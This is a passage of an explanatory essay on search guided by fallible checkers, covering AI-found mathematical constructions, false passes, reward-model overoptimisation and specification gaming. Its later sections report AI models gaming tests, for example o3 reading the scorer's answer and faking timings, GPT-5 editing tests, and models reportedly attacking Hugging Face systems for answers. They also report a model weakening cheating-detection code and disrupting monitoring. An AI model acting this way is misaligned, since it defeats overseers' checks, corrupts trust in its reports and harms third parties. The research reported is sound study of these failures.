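| Points left out | Number for large q | Status |
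|---|---|---|
| Random points | 2.00 q² log q | Proved |
| Quadratic surfaces, with repairs | 2.44 q² log q | Proved for odd q |
| Quadratic surfaces, without the loss | 2.89 q² log q | Conjectured |

People wrote the entire final proof, and AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces do not appear in it. But Tao says the computer explorations played a crucial part in finding it. AlphaEvolve's construction was valuable mainly because someone figured out why it worked and then found a better way to use that idea.

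### An explanation that reached further than search

For some problems, the best solutions are too large for a search to write down. One such problem involves comparing how many different sums and differences a set of whole numbers produces. There are usually more differences, because 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3 but 3 − 5 does not equal 5 − 3. A few sets produce more sums, such as {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}, which has 26 sums and 25 differences.

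Mathematicians measure the effect by dividing the number of sums and the number of differences each by the size of the set, then dividing the logarithm of the first result by the logarithm of the second. This ratio is 1.034 for the set above and cannot exceed 2. AlphaEvolve found a set with a ratio of 1.122, and another system had reached 1.145 by April 2026.

Lin and Li (2026), in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, proved that the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 2. Their first attempt, an ordinary search by an AI agent called Hyra, reached about 1.21. The checker required a complete list of each set's members, which limited how large the sets could be. Lin and Li then let the agent propose constructions and arguments in words, and used a language model to judge them. After about 24 hours, the agent had found the construction used in their proof.

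For every positive even number K, the construction gives a set with a ratio greater than 2K/(K + 3). This formula first guarantees a better result than all the earlier searches at K = 6, where the ratio is above 1.33. That set has about 10¹⁹⁰ members, so no computer could ever list them.

In this case, AI produced much of the explanation as well as the solution. A search whose checker scores lists of numbers can only return a list of numbers, but this search used a judge that evaluates arguments, so it could return an argument. Such a judge can be wrong, so Lin and Li used its verdicts only to guide the search. They checked and rewrote the proof themselves, and also produced a version in Lean.

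### The Fields medallists' statement

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

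Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". Their central claim is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that mass-produced answers will break this connection, and that nobody will develop the ideas they contain. They also say AI could improve mathematical understanding if people use it well.

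The view behind the statement goes back to at least 1994, when the mathematician William Thurston wrote that mathematicians produce "human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared getting a solution from AI to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

Gowers, a Fields Medalist, gives an example of what people learn by working towards a solution themselves. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. These numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 each time. He found that the same process also ends in a constant for higher powers. He did not prove the theorem, but he later understood this part of mathematics much better because he had discovered it himself.

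Gowers still declined to sign. He argues that some mathematicians want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and that the statement risks implying their priorities are wrong. This is a fair objection to calling understanding the primary goal of all mathematics, but someone who cares mostly about solving problems can still regret losing the explanations.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives a better reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, too many for any individual to fully absorb. Mathematicians could use a verified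 machine proof in the same way, and people could choose which results were worth the effort of understanding.

Nguyen's reply works well for theorems used as tools, because a theorem is safe to use wherever its conditions hold. It works less well for the ideas inside a proof. Each part of the classification of the finite simple groups had a human author who could explain it, but there may be nobody who can explain a new machine proof. Someone then has to work out an explanation, as Tao did for the Nikodym sets.

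Whether enough people will work to understand solutions that already work depends partly on what universities and journals reward. In the second response that Proofs and Prompts published, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results. But he points out that mathematical institutions have long judged people by the number of papers they publish. He thinks the medallists' statement missed a chance to demand that these institutions change.

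## Checkers that make mistakes

People can safely use a solution they don't understand only if the checker was right to accept it. A certificate guarantees this, but most checkers make some mistakes, even when the search doesn't target them. An answer key may contain a misprint, and a model trained to imitate human judges may give a high score to a fluent but wrong argument. Even if such errors are rare, most of the candidates that pass can be wrong.

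### How many accepted candidates are correct

Let p be the chance that a candidate from the generator is correct. Let t be the true-pass rate, the chance that a correct candidate passes the check. Let f be the false-pass rate, the chance that a wrong candidate passes. A candidate is correct and passes with probability tp, and is wrong and passes with probability f(1 − p). The share of passing candidates that are correct is therefore tp/(tp + f(1 − p)).

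Suppose a checker passes every correct candidate and 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of the generator's candidates are correct, 10,000 candidates include 100 correct ones, which all pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 99 pass. About half of the accepted candidates are correct. If only 0.01% of the generator's candidates are correct, the same checker accepts the one correct candidate and about 100 wrong ones, so only about one accepted candidate in a hundred is correct.

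When p is small, a problem that is 100 times harder therefore needs a checker with a false-pass rate 100 times lower. For 90% of accepted candidates to be correct, the false-pass rate has to be about 1 in 900 in the first case and 1 in 90,000 in the second.

Very long searches need the strictest checkers. In the search through 10¹⁹ elliptic curves, a checker that wrongly passed one curve in a billion would have returned ten billion false records along with the three real ones. The certificate prevented this because its false-pass rate is zero.

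In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on mathematics problems, which they grouped by how many attempts a language model needed to produce both a solution that passed an automatic checker and one that failed. Human experts then re-marked a sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28% wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. Two language models that re-marked solutions found far fewer errors, 13% and 24% in the hardest group. A designer who relied on these models would have thought the checker much more reliable than it was.

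### The ceiling on repeated attempts

Suppose a search draws N candidates for one problem and submits one at random from those that pass the checker. It succeeds exactly as often as if it had submitted the first one that passed, because the order of the candidates is unrelated to which are correct.

Write a = tp for the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and s = tp + f(1 − p) for the chance that it passes at all. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt i and is correct is (1 − s)ⁱ⁻¹ × a. Adding this up over all N attempts gives the chance of success:

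(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this formula and a longer version for searches that combine several generators. The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts therefore bring the product closer to a/s but never above it.

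This table applies the formula to the two cases above and compares them with a perfect checker:

| Attempts | p = 1%, perfect checker | p = 1%, 1% false passes | p = 0.01%, perfect checker | p = 0.01%, 1% false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 9.5% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 63% | 0.99% |

With ten attempts, the false passes hardly matter. Iyengar proves that over N attempts they can lower the chance of success by at most N times the false-pass rate. A checker that does well in a short trial can therefore still ruin a long search.

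To raise the ceiling, a designer has to improve the generator or the checker. Rejecting correct candidates can also lower the ceiling. If a checker never passes a wrong candidate, rejecting half of the correct ones only doubles the length of the search. If it sometimes does, rejecting correct candidates also reduces the share of passing candidates that are correct.

The formula assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent. A model that keeps producing near-copies of one wrong answer breaks this assumption, and Iyengar warns that predictions for large N may then be inaccurate.

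### Coverage and selection on MATH

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from several language models. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples. On 128 problems from the MATH collection, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000.

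Someone who doesn't have the answer key still has to pick one answer. Brown and colleagues tried picking the most common answer, picking the answer a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by those scores. The method that improved most when they increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 went from 40.5% to 41.4%. In Iyengar's analysis of the same samples, majority voting levels off near 43%.

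Majority voting stops improving because the correct answers that more sampling uncovers are rare. If a model gets a problem right once in 200 attempts and repeats one mistake 50 times, more samples will still tend to contain the mistake more often than the right answer.

The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. It was right in 27% of its attempts on average, so ten attempts would have given 96% coverage if every problem had been equally difficult. Iyengar calculates that the actual coverage was 61%.

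The model produced validly reasoned solutions that a better checker could have selected. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its solutions to simpler school problems, all marked correct, and found that the reasoning was valid in more than 90% of them. It was valid in most solutions even on problems the model rarely got right. They also found a mistake in the answer key for the only one of these problems that a larger model had apparently failed in all 10,000 attempts.

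Repeated sampling looked much better on software, where tests can select among the attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming issues, 250 attempts raised one model's success rate from 15.9% to 56%. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. But the same tests selected the programs and measured the success rate, so any false pass counted as a success.

For 11.3% of the issues, those tests could also pass a program on one run and fail it on the next, although excluding these issues gave similar results. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the collection listed as correct.

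### Weak models and unit tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short coding tasks, then measured their success on much longer test suites. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained no decimals.

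The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs failed the longer tests. For several models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a first attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time. With the same checker, no amount of resampling would bring those models up to GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so this limit is specific to these models and checkers, and better tests would raise it.

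Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm of a false pass by giving a search one point for a correct program, zero if no program passed, and a penalty of c points for a false pass. A problem is then worth attempting only if the share of passing programs that are correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. For a single problem, the best number of attempts is therefore either zero or unlimited.

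Yet when they applied one limit to all the HumanEval tasks with c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. Easy problems usually produce a correct program within a few attempts. Programs that pass later are mostly for hard problems, where false passes are more common. A run of failures is therefore evidence that the problem is hard and that the next pass is more likely to be false. For some other models, false passes increased much more slowly and the best limit was higher.

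The 2026 results support this account. Iyengar's formula gives the exact ceiling. Experts re-marked solutions for Rao and colleagues and found more errors where the model had needed more attempts. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proves that when a search submits the top-scoring candidate, the chance of accepting a bad answer on hard prompts grows with the number of samples.

False passes can also affect training. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Sampling 16 solutions per problem produced three times as many training pairs as sampling two, but the resulting model scored slightly lower on average, 20.7% against 21.7%. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses that passed despite faulty reasoning. Their analysis also suggests that very unusual solutions contributed, because learning from them requires larger and less stable changes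 to the model, even when the solutions are correct.

### Wrong answers that pass and passing answers that are wrong

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which is f. One rate can rise while the other falls.

On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but Stroebl and colleagues had found that the accepted programs of stronger models are wrong *less* often. Both findings can be true, as an example with round numbers shows:

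| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and all pass | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 2% | 30% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 18 | 30 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 15% | 3% |

The likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, while a weak model's programs often fail the simplest test. The strong model is still the safer choice, but a designer who switches to a better generator can't assume the checker's false-pass rate will stay the same.

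Iyengar found that this problem can be corrected for graded checkers. He compared wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model, using 19 reward models as checkers. With a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When he instead set a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only nine. This correction can't be used with an ordinary test suite, which has no pass mark to adjust.

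### When more judges make matters worse

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces errors when the judges make mistakes independently and are usually right. If three independent judges each pass 10% of wrong answers, a majority of them passes only 2.8%. But if each passes 60% of wrong answers, a majority passes 65%, because voting makes the more common verdict even more common.

In practice, judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar studied eight language models' verdicts on answers to 500 MATH problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models, so a majority vote would usually accept them too.

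The ceiling a/s depends on the checker only through the ratio of its false-pass rate f to its true-pass rate t, so adding judges lowers the ceiling whenever it raises this ratio. In one of Iyengar's constructed examples, 40% of answers are correct, and 60% of the wrong answers get mostly favourable verdicts. Replacing one verdict with a very large vote lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

The damage was smaller with real judges. On the MATH problems, replacing one verdict with a majority of nine raised the true-pass rate from 93.1% to 95.5% and the false-pass rate from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase. This lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the success rate barely changed, so the extra verdicts mainly wasted computation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut the false-pass rate by a quarter and raised the true-pass rate by 7%.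 With 64 candidates per question, success rose by 4.8 percentage points. A designer can find out whether extra verdicts help by trying the judges on a sample of problems with known answers.

According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), repeating independent checks on one candidate makes the verdict more reliable if each check passes correct candidates more than half the time and wrong ones less than half the time. Sampling new candidates until one passes does not make the verdict more reliable. The paper adds that agreement across repeated checks does not show that a learned judge is sound.

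### The optimiser's curse

A search with a graded checker usually submits the highest-scoring candidate, so errors in the highest scores matter most. In Iyengar's data, the candidate scored highest by a combination of checkers was correct 86–93% of the time on the MATH problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than when relying on a single judge's verdict.

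The top score is also usually too high. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, and choosing the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors. Smith and Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good and their scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner's score will be about 9 points too high on average, even though each score was unbiased before the selection.

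If the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. When quality and the checker's errors are independent and normally distributed, that part is V/(V + E) of the lead on average, where V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the errors. If V and E are equal, half of the lead comes from the checker's errors on average.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in searches where language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the search kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. They compared the final scores with accuracy on 600 other questions. With 16 test questions, the scores were 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 they were 1 to 5 points too high.

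One more right answer out of 16 adds over 6 points, so chance can easily hide small differences between versions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions were actually better than the current one, depending on the model and task.

Reusing the same questions lets luck build up in the scores over the first few rounds. It may also hold the search back, because later versions have a harder time beating one that got a lucky score. This luck may explain some of the programs in EvoTrace whose public scores rose while their private scores fell.

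Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a new version, but none did better over whole runs than keeping the top scorer. They recommend scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the search never used. This removes the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points.

The curse makes a designer overestimate the winner, but choosing the winner can still be the right decision. If errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, a higher score means higher expected quality, however unreliable the scores are.

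### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that selecting for a higher score can eventually make results worse. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. Collecting enough human choices would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used them to choose the best of n answers from a language model. As n grew, the true quality of the chosen answers rose and then fell.

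Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n). The gain in true quality closely followed d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The decline is slow because d grows slowly. If the gain peaked at 100 answers, then under the formula it would not return to zero until about five million. Reinforcement learning against the same reward models also produced a rise and fall, with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more training data improved the results.

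In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that, in an idealised model, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of ln M or d², whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. With enough selection, doubling the gain therefore means increasing the comparisons from M to about M⁴, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

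In the experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak closely followed this square-root formula. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on ln M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that each further improvement takes far more data.

Newer checkers show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a language model as a judge to score each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions, and its grades were not used in training. On the medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by more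 than 21 points from its peak.

The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a fixed bias in either judge would not make the two scores move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues reduced the fall on science questions to about 16 points by leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step. This suggests that part of the fall came from the generator learning to exploit particular criteria.

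Selecting harder with an imperfect checker does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a checker that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the candidates correctly, so selecting harder does no damage. Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality can't cause a fall either. Gao and colleagues concluded that their reward models must have had errors of some other kind.

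### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

A checker may make a few very large errors. Suppose the candidates' quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The checker measures it exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score.

| Candidates | Average quality of the top scorer | With the bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
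| 100 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Among 100 candidates, usually none triggers the bug. Among 3,000, about three do, and the top scorer is only the best of those three. Among 100,000, about 100 do, and quality recovers because the bug adds the same amount to each of their scores, so the best of them still ranks first.

This recovery does not happen if the checker's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution and have no upper limit. A longer search then keeps finding larger errors, and the top scorer is increasingly likely to be the candidate with the largest error.

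Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for errors that are independent of quality. They studied how the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average falls back to that of an unselected candidate. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

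Selecting with a checker that makes mistakes can be worse than not selecting at all if its errors depend on the quality of the candidates. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how heavier tails can turn optimisation from useless to harmful.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the worst candidates are the most likely to have huge errors in their scores. Selecting for the highest score then drives true quality towards zero, its lowest possible value.

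Designers often try to limit such damage by penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour during training. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the errors in the checker's scores have a heavy tail. A model can behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally give an answer that the checker vastly overrates, which can raise its average score without limit even though its answers are no better overall. The proof does not show that training will find such a model.

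Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, and when the team deliberately searched for extreme scores, it found none large enough to have this effect. So heavy tails are probably not needed to explain the falls in quality that others have measured. Smaller errors can also lower quality if they favour the same kinds of answer that the search makes more common.

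## Checkers that the search exploits

A checker can apply its test correctly and still accept the wrong thing, because the test may differ from what the designer wanted. In 1958 Minsky described how this happens. Some problems have no clear way to recognise a solution, so someone first has to replace them with a well-defined substitute, which the machine then solves. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a good school, so the designer might use good exam results as the substitute.

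In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, explained why this can be dangerous. Like Ashby, he thought machines could go beyond their designers' limits, and he pointed to checkers programs that had learned to beat the people who wrote them. He imagined a learning machine in charge of a nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, since nobody could give it enough experience of real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country.

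Wiener's peacetime example was a machine that runs a bottle factory for maximum output. Unsold bottles could bankrupt the owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started must be sure that its purpose is the one they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

A search *exploits the checker* when it scores well through a flaw in the checker without solving the intended problem. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

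### Ashby's three conditions

Ashby's conditions for a whole society were also a substitute. In the 1956 paper, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he set them at fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A machine could meet all three in ways he would not have wanted:

| Condition | The condition leaves something out | The figures are inaccurate | The society alters the figures |
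|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Forced labour gives everyone a job | People who give up looking for work drop off the register | Ministers redefine "unemployed" |
| Violent crime | A permanent curfew keeps everyone indoors | Victims are too afraid of the police to report attacks | Police chiefs record assaults as minor offences |
| Family income | Prices rise tenfold | Surveys miss families without an address | Officials edit the returns |

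In the paper, the machine stops searching when it receives information that the conditions hold. Ashby's theorem therefore guarantees good reports, but the society will be as good as reported only if those reports are accurate. In the homeostat, the information had to travel only from a magnet to a relay. In an economy, it would pass through employers, police stations and government offices, which are all part of the society that the machine is rearranging.

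Ashby could have added more conditions to rule out forced labour, curfews and inflation, but each condition excludes only an arrangement somebody has already thought of. His method is useful because it tries arrangements the designer would never have considered, which also means the designer can't list all the bad ones in advance.

### Omission, faulty measurement and tampering

The table's columns correspond to three kinds of flaw that have all occurred in real searches: omission, faulty measurement and tampering. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for cases in which artificial evolution had surprised them, and published 32 cases from 90 submissions.

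One group evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two designs that another method had identified as probably the best possible. It met every requirement in the specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The checker scored the design correctly, but the specification omitted a limit on thickness because nobody had thought to include one.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program to control the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. Almost at once, the search produced programs with nearly perfect scores. They applied forces too large for the simulator to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the aircraft or its pilot, which meant that a reasonable criterion was being applied to a faulty measurement.

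In another experiment, a checker scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had tampered with the checker by deleting the files, and the checker gave every candidate full marks when it had nothing to compare their output with.

The kinds can overlap. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making a move very far away. Its opponents ran out of memory when they tried to represent the larger board, and a crash counted as a loss. The player took advantage of rules that set no limit on distance, and it also disabled part of the test by crashing its opponents.

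Distinguishing the three helps a designer choose a remedy. A more accurate simulator would have caught the braking programs but given the thick lens the same high score. Keeping the target files out of reach would have prevented the deletion, but would not fix a criterion that leaves something out.

Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar "cheating phenomenon" when they ran AlphaEvolve on their 67 mathematical problems. One cause was checkers that tested a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the checker tests it only at whole numbers. The function −sin²(πx) passes because it equals zero at every whole number, yet it is negative everywhere in between. Testing more closely spaced points would catch this function but not a similar one that oscillates faster. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from a cheap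 language model when a problem's set-up relied on one.

Lehman and colleagues connect such cases to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, and Campbell's law, named after the Donald Campbell who wrote about blind variation. Both concern measures that stop working once people use them as targets. Lenses designed by people that perform well optically usually have a practical thickness too, because no engineer would draw a lens 20 metres thick. The specification worked for such lenses, but the search was not restricted to them. Goodhart's law fits omission and faulty measurement well. Tampering goes further, because a checker that has lost its target files no longer measures the candidates at all.

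We can't tell from the collection how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose the cases for being surprising. They say that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected.

### Why a search concentrates on a flaw

Suppose one in every 1,000 of a generator's attempts exploits a flaw in the checker and always passes, while 10% of the other, genuine attempts pass. If all the attempts are independent, exploits make up about 1% of those that pass, whether the search makes a thousand attempts or a million.

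Now suppose that every round presents a new problem and that the attempts in each round copy the methods that passed in the round before. An honest method that solved the last problem has a 10% chance of solving the next one, but the exploit works on every problem. The ratio of exploits to honest attempts therefore grows tenfold each round. Over five rounds, the exploits' share rises from 0.1% to 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and then 99%.

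The speed depends on how well the honest methods work. If they passed half the time, the ratio would only double each round, and the exploits would take ten rounds to reach 50%. If they always passed, the exploits' share wouldn't grow. Exploitation therefore spreads fastest on problems that the generator can't yet solve, which are also where a designer most needs help.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs in which small language models learned to write code under checkers with known flaws. They noted the step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited the checker. Models reached this point sooner when they made more attempts per problem, probably partly because a larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a rare exploit for training to reinforce, just as it is more likely to contain a rare correct answer. Models that cheated more often at the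 start did not always reach it sooner. Putting easy problems before hard ones, which designers often do to help a model learn, also made exploitation worse.

Some flaws in a checker are easier to find than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploitation began as early as step 68 of training for one bias and as late as step 478 for another. According to the paper, a model finds a bias sooner if the bias favours a feature that good answers already tend to have.

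Training against flawed tests, like training against a reward model, can make true quality rise and then fall. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three known flaws. The model's score on those tests climbed to 86%, but its score on a complete set not used in training peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

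A language model can also settle on an exploit without any training, if it remembers its earlier attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played ten games in a row of Wordle, in which players guess a hidden word, and could cheat to find the answer. Two models never cheated. The other three often played several games before cheating, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

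### Language models and their tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found many exploits when it tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and a scoring program would time it and compare its output with a correct answer. o3's program took the answer that the scoring program had already calculated instead of doing the calculation itself, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

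METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a cheating rate of 0.7% across a large collection of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a collection of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on the research tasks because o3 could read their whole scoring program or because they were harder. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

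Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating without having to judge each case. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For instance, a test might require a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told the models that the instructions took priority and that they must not modify the tests. A solution that followed the instructions could not pass, so every pass was an exploit.

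On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the tests 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote programs that recognised a particular test and treated it differently. An honest solution would fail all of these tasks, so models probably cheat much less often on ordinary ones.

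Telling a model not to cheat has mixed results. METR tested several prompts on a task where o3 normally cheated in 80% of runs, running the model 20 times with each prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. The rate was still 80% when the prompt said not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the designer had probably intended. With only 20 runs per prompt, the difference could easily be due to chance.

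By contrast, one prompt in ImpossibleBench told models to stop and report any test that contradicted the instructions. This stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of problems from 92% to 1%. In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help, which cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Giving models an honest way out may therefore work better than a prohibition. But the option to ask for help made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, and o3 still cheated on 33% of the problems under the stricter prompt.

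Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, also tested models outside programming. In one of their eight settings, a model answers customers' questions and is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its service. It can raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers. Every model they tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time.

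They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The comparison also can't show whether the later models had been rewarded for similar exploits in training.

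Newer models have found more elaborate exploits. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of real programming issues. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. This is cheating if the purpose is to test the model's ability, but someone who only wants a working program may be happy with a fix from elsewhere.

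In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test collections, apparently to get the answers. They also attacked several other organisations. Designers may therefore need to consider more than whether a candidate could alter the checker, since a capable generator can reach anything connected to it.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero reports that Cursor and ImpossibleBench generally found more cheating in more capable models, each with an exception for one company's models, and that another set of tests found less.

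### How learned exploitation spreads

A model that learns to exploit one checker may also exploit others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a toy problem with a flawed checker and then gave them two collections of ordinary programming tasks. The models cheated on these too, though less often on the harder collection.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether learning to cheat on tests also leads to other kinds of bad behaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training process that could be cheated in those ways. As the model learned to cheat, it also became much more likely to deceive people and disrupt monitoring, although the training did not reward either. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken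 the code about 12% of the time.

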